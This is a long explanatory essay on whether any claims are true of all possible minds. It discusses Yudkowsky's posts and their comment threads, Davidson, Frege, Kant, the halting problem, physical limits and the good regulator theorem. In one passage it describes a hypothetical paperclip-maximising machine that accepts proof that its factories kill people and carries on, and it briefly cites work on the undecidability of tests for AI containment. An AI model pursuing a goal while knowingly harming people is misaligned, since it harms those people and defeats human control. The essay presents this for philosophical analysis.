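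Armok_GoB suggested a cruder test, which counts a mind as sane or intelligent enough if it is effective enough to threaten his values. He said that the flu virus and an AI devoted to making paperclips would both pass, while an AI that learned the opposite of what experience teaches would fail. Achmiz jokingly asked how teaching mathematics to the flu virus was going, and the reply was that it hadn't been wrong about anything so far. As the joke illustrates, a test based only on effects can admit systems that don't process arguments at all.

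### Must a mind be mostly right?

To an observer who saw only its behaviour, the mind that wants to die and avoids poison would seem to want to live and to reason normally. What could make it true that it instead has a strange desire and a strange way of reasoning? The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a creature has beliefs and desires only if it makes sense to an interpreter, and that they cannot be wildly different from anything its behaviour suggests.

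In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson imagines someone who has to understand a speaker without a dictionary or any knowledge of the speaker's beliefs. Kurt says "Es regnet" when it is raining near him, and generally not at other times. The interpreter would naturally conclude that the words mean "It is raining". But this follows only if Kurt is usually right about the weather. If he might always be wrong, the words could mean "It is dry", or anything else. An interpreter therefore has to assume that most of a speaker's beliefs are true and consistent with one another, an assumption Davidson called the *principle of charity*.

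Davidson thought that the principle of charity was more than a useful method. On his view, if nobody can interpret a creature as having mostly true and consistent beliefs, there is no reason to say that it has beliefs at all. He also argued that people need many true beliefs in order to have false ones. If someone who thinks the Earth is flat had no true beliefs about it, such as that people live on it or that it is very large, it would be hard to explain why the mistake was about the Earth and not something else. If Davidson is right, no possible mind has beliefs that are nearly all false, however many strings there are.

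Davidson's principle of charity does little to support universally compelling arguments. Two people can agree about rain, chairs, breakfast and millions of other things, and still disagree about one argument. Davidson also held that only creatures with language have beliefs, which excludes dogs and young babies. Most people would say that a dog has a mind, so his conclusion is best understood as a conditional universal claim about minds that have beliefs.

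The most serious objection is that a mind could exist even if we couldn't interpret it. Thomas Nagel noted in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that some humans can never understand general relativity, and that we can imagine a whole species like that. The theory would still be meaningful if nobody in that species could grasp it, and there may likewise be thoughts that we can't grasp. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), Stephen Stich argued that describing what others believe is in effect comparing them with ourselves. If a creature is so different from us that we can't describe its beliefs, this may show only that our vocabulary is limited. Davidson's boundary would then depend on using humans as the standard for minds in general, which Yudkowsky warned against.

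Davidson replied by imagining an interpreter who knows everything about the world except what the speaker believes and means. He argued that this interpreter would also have to use charity, and would judge the speaker by correct standards. If the interpreter found the speaker mostly right, the speaker would therefore be mostly right. Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected in 1985 that this shows only what would be true if such an interpreter existed. Someone who knew everything about a brain also might not have to rely on charity, because they might be able to work out what its states represent from how those states arose.

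Davidson's point about the Earth holds up better against this criticism than his point about interpreters. A state that has never had a reliable connection to anything isn't obviously a belief about anything. But a past connection may be enough. An accurate map of a town is still a map of that town after an earthquake destroys most of the streets, even though most of what it shows is now false. Similarly, a mind could form true beliefs about its surroundings and then wake up somewhere else. Davidson could answer that its general beliefs, such as that solid objects don't pass through walls, would still be true. This is plausible, but he never found a clear way to count beliefs, so it is hard to say whether these general beliefs would make up *most* of what the mind believes.

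### Can a mind have a different logic?

In the foreword to *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), the German logician Gottlob Frege asked what we should say if we met beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours. He was attacking *psychologism*, the view that the laws of logic describe how people happen to think. Its followers could say only that one set of laws holds for them and another for us. Frege answered that we would have discovered "a hitherto unknown type of madness". He thought the beings would be wrong, because logic describes what is true and not how anybody thinks.

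If such beings are possible, the claim that every mind thinks in accordance with the laws of logic is false. Frege seems to allow that they are possible. He wrote that although we can't reject the law that every object is identical with itself, we can still suppose that other beings do reject it, but not that they are right to do so.

The American philosopher James Conant argued in "The Search for Logically Alien Thought" (1991) that Frege can't consistently say this, because Frege also held that the laws of logic tell us how to think if we are to think at all. To disagree with us, the beings would have to deny something we assert, and one statement denies another only if the two can't both be true. So unless their statements stand in logical relations to ours, we have no grounds for saying that they disagree with us, or even that they make statements. Conant, who drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's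 early work, concluded that when we try to imagine logically alien thought, we imagine nothing and only have the illusion of understanding the words we put together.

An example from Wittgenstein's later work shows why the aliens are so hard to identify. He imagined people who price wood by how much ground the pile covers, whatever its height. If someone spreads out a tall pile, they say that there is now more wood and that it costs more. They seem to reason by a different logic, but perhaps "more wood" in their language just means wood that covers more ground, in which case their logic is the same as ours and only their way of setting prices is odd. The better we understand them, the less alien their logic looks, and if we can't understand them at all, we don't know whether they have a logic.

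Conant's conclusion doesn't establish a law that all minds obey. If "some minds think illogically" is nonsense that only seems to describe an exception, as he suggests, then its denial is nonsense too, because putting "not" in front of nonsense doesn't produce a truth. *The Logical Alien* (2020), edited by Sofia Miguens, reprints the essay with responses from eight philosophers, including Barry Stroud, A. W. Moore and Charles Travis, and Conant's long replies.

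In "Frege, Kant, and the Logic in Logicism" (2002), John MacFarlane suggested a way for Frege to count his aliens as thinkers. On MacFarlane's reading, a thinker doesn't have to obey the laws of logic, but has to be open to criticism for breaking them. A chess player who moves a rook diagonally can be criticised for making an illegal move, but a toddler who pushes the same rook across the board can't, because the toddler isn't playing chess. Similarly, beings who contradict the laws of logic could be thinking, but badly. This reading fits Frege's remark about madness better than Conant's does. It also fits actual people, such as the British logician Graham Priest, who believes that some contradictions are true, for example that "This sentence is false" is both true and false. His critics say he is mistaken, but they don't deny that he has a mind.

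MacFarlane's reading also has a limit. If somebody made only illegal moves, we would eventually stop saying they were playing chess. Similarly, a mind can probably break some logical laws some of the time, but it is doubtful that anything that broke all of them all of the time would still be thinking. The remaining universal claim is roughly that every thinker follows logic to some extent. This isn't trivial, but it is much weaker than the claim Frege's aliens would refute, and nobody has said how much logic a thinker must follow.

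### Logically possible, physically possible and buildable minds

People who talk about "all possible minds" can also mean different kinds of possibility. A mind is *logically possible* if its description contains no contradiction, *physically possible* if the laws of nature also allow it to exist, and *buildable* if engineers or some natural process could produce it with the resources available. Each category includes the next, so a claim about all logically possible minds covers the other two kinds as well, but a claim that is true of every buildable mind may be false of minds that are not buildable.

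Yudkowsky's posts use two of these notions. The first post says that for almost any "logically consistent" property, some mind has it. *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, published a day later, denies that objectivity could depend on an argument that persuades "all physically possible minds". In it he reasons that if one physical system responds to an argument in one way, another system could respond differently. A commenter objected that he was no longer talking only about minds. The objection is correct on that point, since a rock also responds to an argument differently from a person. To reach a conclusion about minds, he needs a reason to think that the second system is still a mind.

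The trillion-bit bound limits the length of a mind's description but not the time, memory or energy the mind needs, so it doesn't correspond to any of the three kinds of possibility. A program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible game would take up far less than a trillion bits. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are about 10^120 such games. A computer that examined 10^18 of them every second would need 10^102 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. An otherwise ordinary mind that had this program and was willing to wait for it to finish would still fit within the bound. So "no mind plays perfect chess" is false of the minds within the bound, but it may well be true of all physically possible minds, unless chess has a shortcut that nobody has found.

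Yudkowsky's limit of a trillion bits also excludes minds that physics seems to allow. The Bekenstein bound implies that a region with the size and mass of a human brain can hold at most about 2.6 × 10^42 bits of information. The number of different brain-sized minds would therefore be finite. But this bound is more than 10^30 times as large as Yudkowsky's limit, so there may be physically possible minds whose shortest descriptions are far too long for his count.

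"Specified in a trillion bits" can mean two things, and AIXI meets the bound on only one of them. If any exact description counts, AIXI meets it, because Hutter's one-line definition and the mathematics needed to understand it take up much less than a trillion bits. If the description has to be a program that a computer could run, AIXI doesn't meet it, because no program of any length carries out the definition. The argument treats minds as strings that a machine can read, which fits the second meaning better. On that meaning, the bound covers only computable minds whose programs are at most a trillion bits long.

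Whether a mind is buildable depends on what the builders know, so it can change over time. The 2013 post conceded that minds which reject logic or learn nothing from experience would probably never evolve, and wouldn't last long if someone programmed them. A commenter in 2008 gave a more discouraging example. The leading AI researchers had once expected to find minds among systems that reason with symbols and Boolean logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), but the commenter believed that this enormous space contains no minds at all. Taken literally, this can't be right if minds are computable, because every digital computer is made of circuits that perform these operations. It is more plausible as a claim about programs that store their knowledge as explicit logical statements.

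## Can a counterexample be built instead of counted?

On 26 June 2008, the day after he published the counting argument, Yudkowsky described a way to build an exception to a universal claim, which the count doesn't provide. *No Universally Compelling Arguments* repeats the count, then describes how to take a mind that some argument persuades and redesign it so that the argument no longer persuades it. If the redesign works, "every mind accepts this argument" is false, and nobody needs to estimate its probability.

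Yudkowsky thinks this conclusion frightens some people because they feel that if even one possible mind could never be persuaded that the sky is blue, the colour of the sky must be a matter of opinion. He traces the fear to the idea of a ghost in the machine. On this view, a reasonable core inside the mind decides which of its program's suggestions to follow. A valid argument would then persuade every mind eventually, because the core would overrule any faulty code. Yudkowsky replies that "the code is the AI", so there is no separate core to overrule it.

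### The little grey man

Suppose a mind hears an argument and accepts it at time T. If the mind is a physical system, something physical happens in it when it accepts. In Yudkowsky's example, a transistor outputs +3 volts. We can then design another mind that is the same except for a tiny trapdoor under that transistor. At time T, a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, so the altered mind doesn't accept the argument.

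Like the original, the altered mind obeys the laws of physics, and its designer put the little grey man there. Anyone who claims that the argument must persuade this mind too has to explain what would stop the little grey man. Yudkowsky imagines a little blue woman, whom nobody built into the system, appearing from nowhere to strangle him because the argument is so compelling. Yudkowsky concludes that compulsion is "a property of minds that process arguments", not of the arguments themselves.

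A real designer could replace the little grey man with a few lines of code that check the time, or compare what the mind hears with a stored copy of the argument. Specifying one nanosecond in a century takes 62 bits. Storing an argument a million characters long takes 8 million bits, less than a hundred-thousandth of the trillion-bit bound. The altered mind therefore fits within the bound unless the original was already very close to it.

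The construction needs only one mind that accepts the argument and one change to that mind. (If no mind accepts the argument, the argument isn't universally compelling.) The construction involves no probabilities and would work just as well if the space of possible minds were small. It directly addresses whether a mind could lack the property, which the count left open.

The argument assumes that minds are physical systems. Someone who believes in immaterial souls could say that the transistor only carries out what the soul has decided. But they would still have to explain why every possible soul would decide the same way.

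A designer could also build a mind that inspects its own code and rejects the parts it finds unreasonable. The inspector is also code, even though it resembles the ghost, and somebody else could build one with different standards. The commenter Roko suggested giving an AI a lot of knowledge about what people think is right and letting it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code would run while the AI made that judgement, and where that code would come from. Roko answered that if we already knew, the AI wouldn't be smarter than us. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that every AI would have the same code.

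### Two minds are enough

The LessWrong discussion of May 2013 produced some simpler exceptions. Suppose mind A has some way of judging arguments, and mind B runs a copy of A and adopts the opposite verdict. No argument can persuade both. The designer of the little grey man has to prepare for one particular argument, but these two minds work as a counterexample to any argument, including those that nobody has thought of yet.

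B isn't always consistent, though. Suppose A hears one argument that the number of stars in our galaxy is even and another that it is odd, and rejects both as weak. B accepts both, so it believes the number is both even and odd. It is also debatable whether B is unpersuaded when A accepts an argument. B runs a copy of A, and if that copy counts as a mind, then B contains a mind that has accepted the argument, along with a device that announces the opposite.

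A mind that automatically rejects every argument would be simpler still. One commenter thought such a mind alone would settle the matter. Another described a program that prints the number 3 whatever anyone tells it, and said that no input could make it output that force-feeding chickens is immoral. DaFranker listed further ways to alter a mind that accepts an argument. A designer could make it unable to receive the argument or understand the language, or make it destroy itself on hearing it.

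These examples support two different claims. "For every argument, some mind rejects it" is weaker than "some mind rejects every argument", just as "everyone has a mother" is weaker than "someone is everyone's mother". The little grey man supports the weaker claim, which is all Yudkowsky needs, and the altered mind can be normal in every other way. The stronger claim requires a mind that no argument could persuade, and it is much easier to doubt that such a thing is a mind.

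### What the construction can't change

An altered system refutes a universal claim about minds only if it is still a mind. The program that prints 3 isn't a mind on any ordinary definition, and the critic who started the 2013 discussion said that something unable to process arguments isn't reasonably called one. The little grey man is a better example, because a mind that responds differently at one moment is presumably still a mind.

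The altered mind also has to lack the property, not just seem to lack it. Yudkowsky describes the voltage as "indicating" that the mind has accepted the argument. If the transistor only controls what the mind says, the altered mind has still accepted the argument and now denies it, just as bending the needle on a fuel gauge doesn't change how much fuel is in the tank. To make the mind unconvinced, a designer would have to change the process that leads to acceptance, for example by changing how much the mind trusts one of the premises. This is a bigger change than reversing a voltage, but it seems possible, since people already differ in which premises they trust.

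The construction works best for claims about how minds respond to one particular input. Curiosity is harder to remove, because a mind can still be curious if the little grey man stops it from asking one question. He would have to step in every time it began to explore anything. The designer would then need to show that what remained could still think, which would require describing how an incurious mind works.

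For some universal claims, no finite series of small changes to a mind will produce a counterexample. One is the claim that no mind can tell, for every program, whether it will halt. If a mind gives the wrong answer for one program, a little grey man can correct that answer, and more of them can correct more answers. But there are infinitely many programs, and no finite list of corrections would remove all the mistakes. If one did, the mind and the list would together form a program that solves the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

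### Minds that reject logic or evidence

The post of 26 June was mainly about morality, and some readers thought that mathematics and science were different. The LessWrong post of November 2013 aimed to correct this view, after a commenter told its writer that of course those subjects have universally compelling arguments. It described three kinds of mind that would reject such arguments.

One kind of mind doesn't use *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us conclude B from "if A, then B" and "A". The post illustrates this with "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", a dialogue Lewis Carroll published in 1895. The Tortoise asks Achilles to persuade someone who accepts two premises, A and B, but not the conclusion Z that follows from them. Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept a further premise C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still won't accept Z. Achilles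 then needs a premise D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on without end.

The Tortoise already has enough premises, so adding more doesn't help. He still has to draw the conclusion, and he can't do that just by agreeing to another statement. A mind must already follow some rule of inference before it can draw a conclusion from an argument.

Another kind of mind reasons *counter-inductively*. The more often something has happened, the less this mind expects it to happen again. Yudkowsky joked that if we asked such minds why they keep using a method that always fails, they would answer, "Because it's never worked for us before!" To them, past failure is a reason to expect success. We can't refute them by pointing out that induction has worked well so far, because only someone who already trusts induction would take its past success as a reason to expect more.

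*No Universally Compelling Arguments* has a less extreme example. Someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. By Laplace's rule of succession, the next ball is red with probability 5/7. Yudkowsky says that another mind with a different prior could follow the rules of probability equally well and arrive at 2/7. He doesn't give the prior, but one that works is certainty that the barrel began with six red and six white balls. After the five draws, two of the seven remaining balls are red. This prior would be sensible only for someone who had watched the barrel being filled.

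The third kind of mind never learns. The November post takes its example from Yudkowsky, who imagined a monkey filling an urn with ten balls, choosing each independently with a 1/4 probability of red. Someone draws three balls without putting them back, and all are red. The probability that the fourth is red is still 1/4.

With two balls, the probability that both are red is 1/16, and the probability that the first is red and the second white is 3/16. Once the first ball is red, only these two cases remain. The second case is three times as likely as the first, so the second ball is red with probability 1/4, the same as before the draw. As in DaFranker's coin-toss model, a mind that is certain of this prior learns nothing from past cases, even though it calculates correctly.

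The minds in the barrel and urn examples simply start from different assumptions, whereas the little grey man example involves a fault that somebody built into the mind. Yudkowsky considers whether we could remove all of a mind's assumptions and then persuade it with an argument that starts from nothing. He calls this imagined listener an "ideal philosopher of perfect emptiness" and says that removing every assumption would leave a rock.

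### Truth without universal agreement

In the November post, the writer says he used to be disturbed by the thought that some young-earth creationists might never change their minds, whatever the evidence. He had come to accept that such minds are certainly possible. But the Earth is still about 4.5 billion years old, and a mind that can't be persuaded of this is wrong. He concluded that the lack of universally compelling moral arguments is not a reason to doubt that there are moral truths.

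Yudkowsky gave a moral example in a later post in his series. Three people find a pie, and one of them, a psychopath, insists on having all of it. Yudkowsky says fairness is everyone getting a third, not whatever everyone thinks is fair, so the psychopath's disagreement doesn't change which division is fair.

Under the November post, a commenter named Jack objected that it is unclear how new information should change a moral belief. Another commenter, pragmatist, answered that it is often clear to someone who already has a moral theory. If we learn that a child is hiding in a barrel, we should conclude that we shouldn't use it for target practice. This assumes that harming children is wrong, but pragmatist pointed out that learning about facts also depends on earlier beliefs. Jack asked whether the argument was that moral beliefs must be true because nobody has managed to justify induction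 or logic either. pragmatist replied that the comparison only answers one objection to moral truth and isn't meant to prove that there is any. It can't do more than answer that objection, because an astrologer could make the same comparison.

In another LessWrong discussion, someone imagined we had found a perfect procedure for telling truth from falsehood. Said Achmiz pointed out that he could still build a mind that didn't use the procedure, or that used it for everything except one argument. So even if we could prove every truth, some possible mind would reject the proof.

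### Is the conclusion trivial?

One of the first commenters in 2008 was puzzled that anyone needed to be told this. The commenter wrote that we meet irrational people every day and nobody believes an argument could persuade every mind, and that the serious view is that some arguments would persuade any sufficiently *rational* mind. Somebody replied that few people would openly claim to have an argument that persuades anyone, but most people argue as though they did. In 2013 one of Yudkowsky's defenders agreed that the argument was trivial and suggested that this was why Yudkowsky had spent so few words on it.

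Yudkowsky was criticising people who thought that nobody would need to program morality into an AI, because any AI would inevitably discover it. He named the novelist John C. Wright, who devoted tens of pages of his *Golden Age* trilogy to a universal morality of this kind. He also included himself in 1996, when he hoped that an AI free from human control would become virtuous on its own.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that these people were thinking of advanced minds, and a program that prints 3 doesn't show that they were wrong. In November 2013, a commenter called nshepperd described a construction that leaves a mind's intelligence intact. If a machine can accurately work out which actions lead to which outcomes, a designer can add an instruction to choose whichever action produces the most paperclips, or the most of anything else. If we prove to this machine that its factories will kill people,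 it will believe us and carry on, because accepting a fact doesn't change its goal. Another commenter added that it might agree that killing people is what humans call evil.

This is a stronger counterexample than the little grey man because it doesn't require the machine to be mistaken about any fact. It wouldn't convince someone who thinks a fully rational mind must also have moral goals. But that person means something other than the ability to work out what leads to what, and needs a separate argument to connect that ability to moral goals.

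### Persuasion and commitment

The critic in the May 2013 discussion thought Yudkowsky had refuted a claim that nobody of significance had ever made. The critic wrote that philosophers who believe in universally compelling moral arguments mean that every mind is rationally committed to the conclusion, whether or not it knows or admits this, not that every mind would be persuaded.

For example, someone who believes that all whales are mammals and that Moby is a whale is committed to the conclusion that Moby is a mammal. If they deny it, they are still committed to it and are being inconsistent. The little grey man can change which conclusions a mind accepts, but not what follows from its beliefs. Similarly, if he made a calculator display 13 for 7 + 5, the sum would still be 12.

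The critic's main example was the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who distinguished *hypothetical imperatives*, such as "if you want to catch the train, leave now", from the *categorical imperative*, which applies to people whatever they want. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he stated it as a rule to act only on principles that you could also will to be universal laws. Suppose someone borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing they won't. If everybody did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the trick would no longer work. So the borrower can't will that everyone act on the same principle.

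Kant held that this law applies to all rational beings. The critic took this to cover every mind capable of action, which leaves out many of the designs in Yudkowsky's count. Kant didn't claim that everyone obeys the law or could be persuaded to. So a swindler who rejects the categorical imperative doesn't refute him, and neither does a mind designed to reject it.

Several people replied that they didn't know what "committed" meant. DaFranker said that a mind either accepts an argument and changes its beliefs or does neither. Another commenter suggested that a mind is committed to whatever it *would* believe after reflection, with accurate information and much greater intelligence. Under that definition, commitment still depends on what would persuade the mind, so the little grey man can wait until the mind has finished reflecting. A third commenter thought that nobody could define the word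 in a way that was both checkable and interesting.

The critic then defined an argument as universally compelling if a mind can reject it only by believing a contradiction. In principle we can check this by writing down what the mind believes and trying to derive a contradiction. But very few arguments would meet this definition. Somebody who refuses to believe that Moby is a mammal can avoid contradiction by deciding that Moby isn't a whale. As an opponent pointed out, a mind that is determined enough to reject a conclusion can give up whatever beliefs lead to it. The only conclusions it can't escape are those whose denial is contradictory in itself, and those that follow from beliefs no mind could give up.

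The critic accepted this, and claimed that every mind is committed to at least one belief just by being a mind. The example was the law of non-contradiction, which says that a statement and its denial can't both be true. If the law were false, the critic argued, some contradiction would be true. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including the law itself, so the law is true either way. The opponent objected that this uses logic to justify logic, and that nonsense can also seem convincing to somebody with a brain injury. The proof also doesn't rule out that the law is both true and false, which is possible if contradictions can be true.

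Even if the law of non-contradiction passes the test, the categorical imperative seems much less likely to. The swindler can want to break a promise while other people keep theirs without contradicting himself. Kant observed that wrongdoers usually want an exception for themselves, not a world in which everyone does the same. The critic's opponent gave a stranger example, an agent that wants to make paperclips while everybody else makes magnets.

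The critic replied that reasons are general. If two people have exactly the same evidence, it can't be a reason for only one of them to believe something. Likewise, if I have a reason to act that doesn't depend on what I want, everyone else has that reason too. But the agent that makes paperclips can accept that reasons are general and hold that everyone has a reason to do what they want, a general principle that gives different agents different things to do. A Kantian has to show that some reasons don't depend on what anyone wants. The opponent denied that there are any, claiming that "should" always refers to somebody's preferences, and the critic rightly answered that this claim also needs an argument.

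Mathematicians can often check what somebody is committed to. A commenter in November 2013 gave the example of constructivists, mathematicians who reject the *law of the excluded middle*, which says that every statement is either true or false. If a constructivist uses this law in a proof, other mathematicians can point to the line. Nobody in these discussions identified a comparable step in the swindler's reasoning.

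## Which claims about all minds are true?

Some universal claims about minds hold no matter how many possible designs there are. The halting example from the comments under *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* is one, once we correct its wording.

### Why no program solves the halting problem

Every machine either halts or runs forever. One very short program prints "halts" whatever machine we ask it about, and another always prints "runs forever". For any given machine, one of these two programs gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. But Turing proved that no single program gives the right answer for every machine.

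To see why, take any program M that is supposed to do the job. We give M the text of another program, and M answers "halts" or "runs forever". Now write a program D that asks M about D itself and does the opposite. If M answers "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If M answers "runs forever", D stops at once. M is wrong about D in both cases, and if M never answers, it has failed as well. (D needs a copy of its own text, but programmers have a standard trick for writing programs that can print themselves.)

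The proof works for any M, so the number of programs doesn't matter. Raising the bound by one bit doubles the number of programs that might solve the halting problem, but each new program also has its own D. In DaFranker's formula, the probability p that a given design is an exception is exactly zero.

In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky notes that no closed computable system can solve the general halting problem. He also mentions a version for programs of limited size, which gives a more precise universal claim. Any program M that tries to predict halting fails on a program D, which consists of M and a short, fixed piece of extra code. A trillion-bit mind therefore can't correctly predict halting for all programs up to a trillion bits plus the length of that extra code.

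Just below this limit, some design within Yudkowsky's bound can settle the halting problem for every program of up to about 999 billion bits, given enough time. A small case shows how. There are 15 strings of up to three bits. Suppose each is a program, and a mind knows only that nine of them halt. It can run all 15 side by side, wait until nine have stopped, and conclude that the other six never will. The number nine fits in four bits. In the same way, the number of halting programs of up to n bits fits in about n bits and is enough to settle the question for all of them. A mind that takes up a billion bits apart from this number could carry a number of 999 billion bits, and one of the possible numbers is the correct count. Nobody could find this design or wait for its answers, but it exists, so the existence reading is correct about it.

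The halting limit applies to everything, not only to minds, as the commenter who raised it conceded. It is still a true and informative claim about minds, just as "every whale is warm-blooded" is a true and informative claim about whales, even though it follows from a fact about all mammals. The limit means that no mind, however advanced, will ever have a perfect general method for checking programs.

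It is harder to say which other limits follow. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) studies when it is logically possible to prove that an arbitrary intelligent machine will behave in a certain way, such as acting morally or staying contained. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) had used computability theory to argue that no general test for containment can exist. Fox finds that Rice's theorem does not, in general, rule out tests of behavior. As usually stated, the theorem applies only to tests of what programs compute, and only if those tests must work for all programs. Anyone can test whether a machine's program is shorter than a megabyte, and a test that only had to work for machines of one simple kind might also be possible.

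### What does "logically consistent" exclude?

A commenter defending Yudkowsky thought the phrase "almost any kind of logically consistent property" already excluded the halting example. Whether this defence works depends on what the property must be consistent with.

If the property only has to be free of contradiction by itself, "gives the right answer to every halting question" counts as consistent, because mathematicians reason without contradiction about idealised machines, called oracles, that do this. The contradiction appears only when we add that the machine is an ordinary program. In this sense, solving the halting problem is a consistent property that no mind within the bound has, and Yudkowsky's sentence is true only because it includes the word "almost".

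If the property must instead be consistent with being a mind, the halting example is excluded, but the sentence then means that if a mind could have some property, some possible mind has it. This is nearly a tautology, since a possible mind *is* a mind that could exist. It falls short of one only because a mind with the property might need a description longer than a trillion bits.

Someone who thinks that every mind is curious can accept this sentence without changing their view, because they believe that being incurious conflicts with being a mind and so isn't a consistent property of minds. Their opponent sees no such conflict. To settle the dispute, they have to find out which properties a mind must have.

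We can't tell whether a mind is possible by trying to picture it, although Yudkowsky wrote of any consistent property "you care to imagine". Mathematicians have known since the eighteenth century that no two positive whole-number cubes add up to a third cube, so no possible mind has found such a pair, yet it is easy to imagine a mathematician who has. It is just as easy to imagine someone who has found an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, and nobody knows whether that is consistent. Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every description in the standard language of logic, whether it contains a contradiction.

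### Can a mind predict its own actions?

In 2008 a commenter claimed, without proof, that no intelligent being can predict its own actions. Taken literally, the claim is false, because most people can predict in the evening that they will brush their teeth the next morning.

We can prove one version with the same trick as the program D. Suppose a machine has to announce at noon which of two buttons it will press at one o'clock. If it always presses the button it didn't announce, its prediction is wrong whatever it announces. The proof assumes that the machine makes its prediction before it acts, has access to the prediction when it acts, and then does the opposite. A machine that always does what it has announced predicts itself perfectly. The proof therefore rules out correct self-prediction only for minds that act against their own predictions.

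A less trivial limit applies to how much a mind can know about its present state. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a calculating machine couldn't fully predict its own future even in a world that obeyed Newton's laws, partly because it would need a complete and current description of itself. A machine with eight bits of memory, for example, has 256 possible states. If it uses four of those bits for a note about its own state, it can write only 16 different notes, so at least one note has to stand for 16 or more states. In general, no machine with a finite memory can use part of that memory to distinguish all the states of the whole. The details the note leaves out might affect what the machine does next.

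A mind can know its own design despite this limit, since a program can contain a full copy of its own code. It can also predict the few things about itself that it cares about, such as whether it will go to work tomorrow.

In "A Turing Test for Free Will" (2012), the physicist Seth Lloyd argued from the theory of computation that no general method lets a decision-maker find out what it will decide faster than by working through the decision. Shortcuts do exist for particular decisions. For example, someone who orders the same breakfast every day can predict their order without considering the menu.

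### Inputs and energy

The claim that every input changes a mind's state is false for a mind that filters out some signals. A weaker claim is that for every mind, *some* input would change its state. This allows for filters, but a mind with no senses might still be an exception. Such a mind could work only on a list of mathematical problems that its designer wrote into it. It would receive no input, yet it is hard to deny that it would be thinking. The weaker claim also doesn't distinguish minds from rocks, because sunlight warms a rock. It may be true that every mind changes its state at some time, since thinking takes time, but rivers change state too, so this doesn't distinguish minds from other things either.

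Physics provides better candidates, but they cover only physically possible minds. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with average energy E can pass through at most 4E/h distinguishable states per second, where h is Planck's constant and E is measured from the system's lowest possible energy. Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter, with all its mass available as energy, could perform about 5 × 10^50 steps per second. If a one-kilogram mind examined one of Shannon's 10^120 chess games per step, it would need about 2 × 10^69 seconds to examine them all, or around 10^51 times the age of the universe.

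Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information always produces heat. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, so a mind that erases 10^21 bits every second must give off at least 3 watts. A mind that never erases anything could, in principle, avoid producing this heat. No signal travels faster than light, so a signal needs at least 0.04 seconds to cross a mind as wide as the Earth.

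If our physical theories are right, these claims are true of every mind that could exist in our universe. They limit how fast minds can think but don't determine what minds want or whether they are curious.

### Must a good regulator contain a model?

More informative claims usually cover only the minds that meet some condition. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem of this kind in the paper "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". A regulator is anything that keeps some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. If the title is right, every mind that controls its surroundings well must be a model of them.

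In the theorem, the system is in some state, the regulator picks an action, and the state and the action together determine the outcome. A regulator is good if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby measured predictability by the *entropy* of the outcomes, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcomes become more spread out.

Suppose a room is draughty half the time. Without a draught, the regulator keeps the room at 20 °C. With one, it chooses at random, with equal probability, between high heat, which gives 20 °C, and low heat, which gives 17 °C. The temperature is then 20 °C three-quarters of the time and 17 °C the rest, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. If the regulator always chose high heat in a draught, the entropy would be zero. More generally, a regulator that mixes actions with different outcomes in the same state can lower the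 entropy by choosing one of them every time. The best regulators therefore mix only actions that have the same outcome, and the simplest of these take one action in each state. Their action depends only on the state, and Conant and Ashby counted this dependence as a model.

The proof doesn't support the title. It covers only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. A regulator that switches at random between two equally good heaters works as well as one that always uses the same heater, but the theorem doesn't apply to it. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes that the original version also assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state. Animals and robots see only part of their surroundings. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network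 to Learn* (2025) calls the premises highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

The "model" may also contain no information, since the rule from states to actions can be constant (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025, *General agents contain world models*). If high heat kept the room at 20 °C with or without a draught, a heater stuck on high would be a perfect regulator and would therefore count as a model of the room. The entropy measure also has the odd result that a regulator holding the room at a steady 60 °C could get a perfect score.

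Some writers still treat the title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper as an accurate statement of what it proved. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) attributes to them the claim that every good regulator must contain a good approximation of the system. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that regulation requires an internal model, but denies that this is evidence of consciousness in machines. A thermostat has a model of room temperature in the relevant sense, and nobody concludes that it is conscious. That objection is right, but the 1970 proof did not establish that regulation requires an internal model.

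### Beliefs that an observer can assign

Virgo and colleagues proved a replacement theorem that needs much weaker premises. They start with an agent, an environment and a "good set" of acceptable situations, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains some collection of situations that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. According to the theorem, an observer can then interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them when its sensors receive new input.

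For example, suppose time passes in whole minutes, and a room warms by one degree per minute when its heater is on and cools by one degree per minute when it is off. A thermostat switches the heater off when the temperature reaches 24 °C and on when it falls to 20 °C. If the room starts in this cycle, it is always between 20 and 23 °C when the heater is on, and between 21 and 24 °C when it is off. An observer can therefore treat "on" as the belief that the room is between 20 and 23 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is between 21 and 24 °C. These beliefs are never false, and they change when the sensor detects that the room has become warm or cold.

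The example shows why the theorem is true. For each state of the agent, the observer lists the environments that form an acceptable pair with it, and calls the list a belief. Since the agent and its environment remain an acceptable pair, the next environment is always on the list for the agent's next state.

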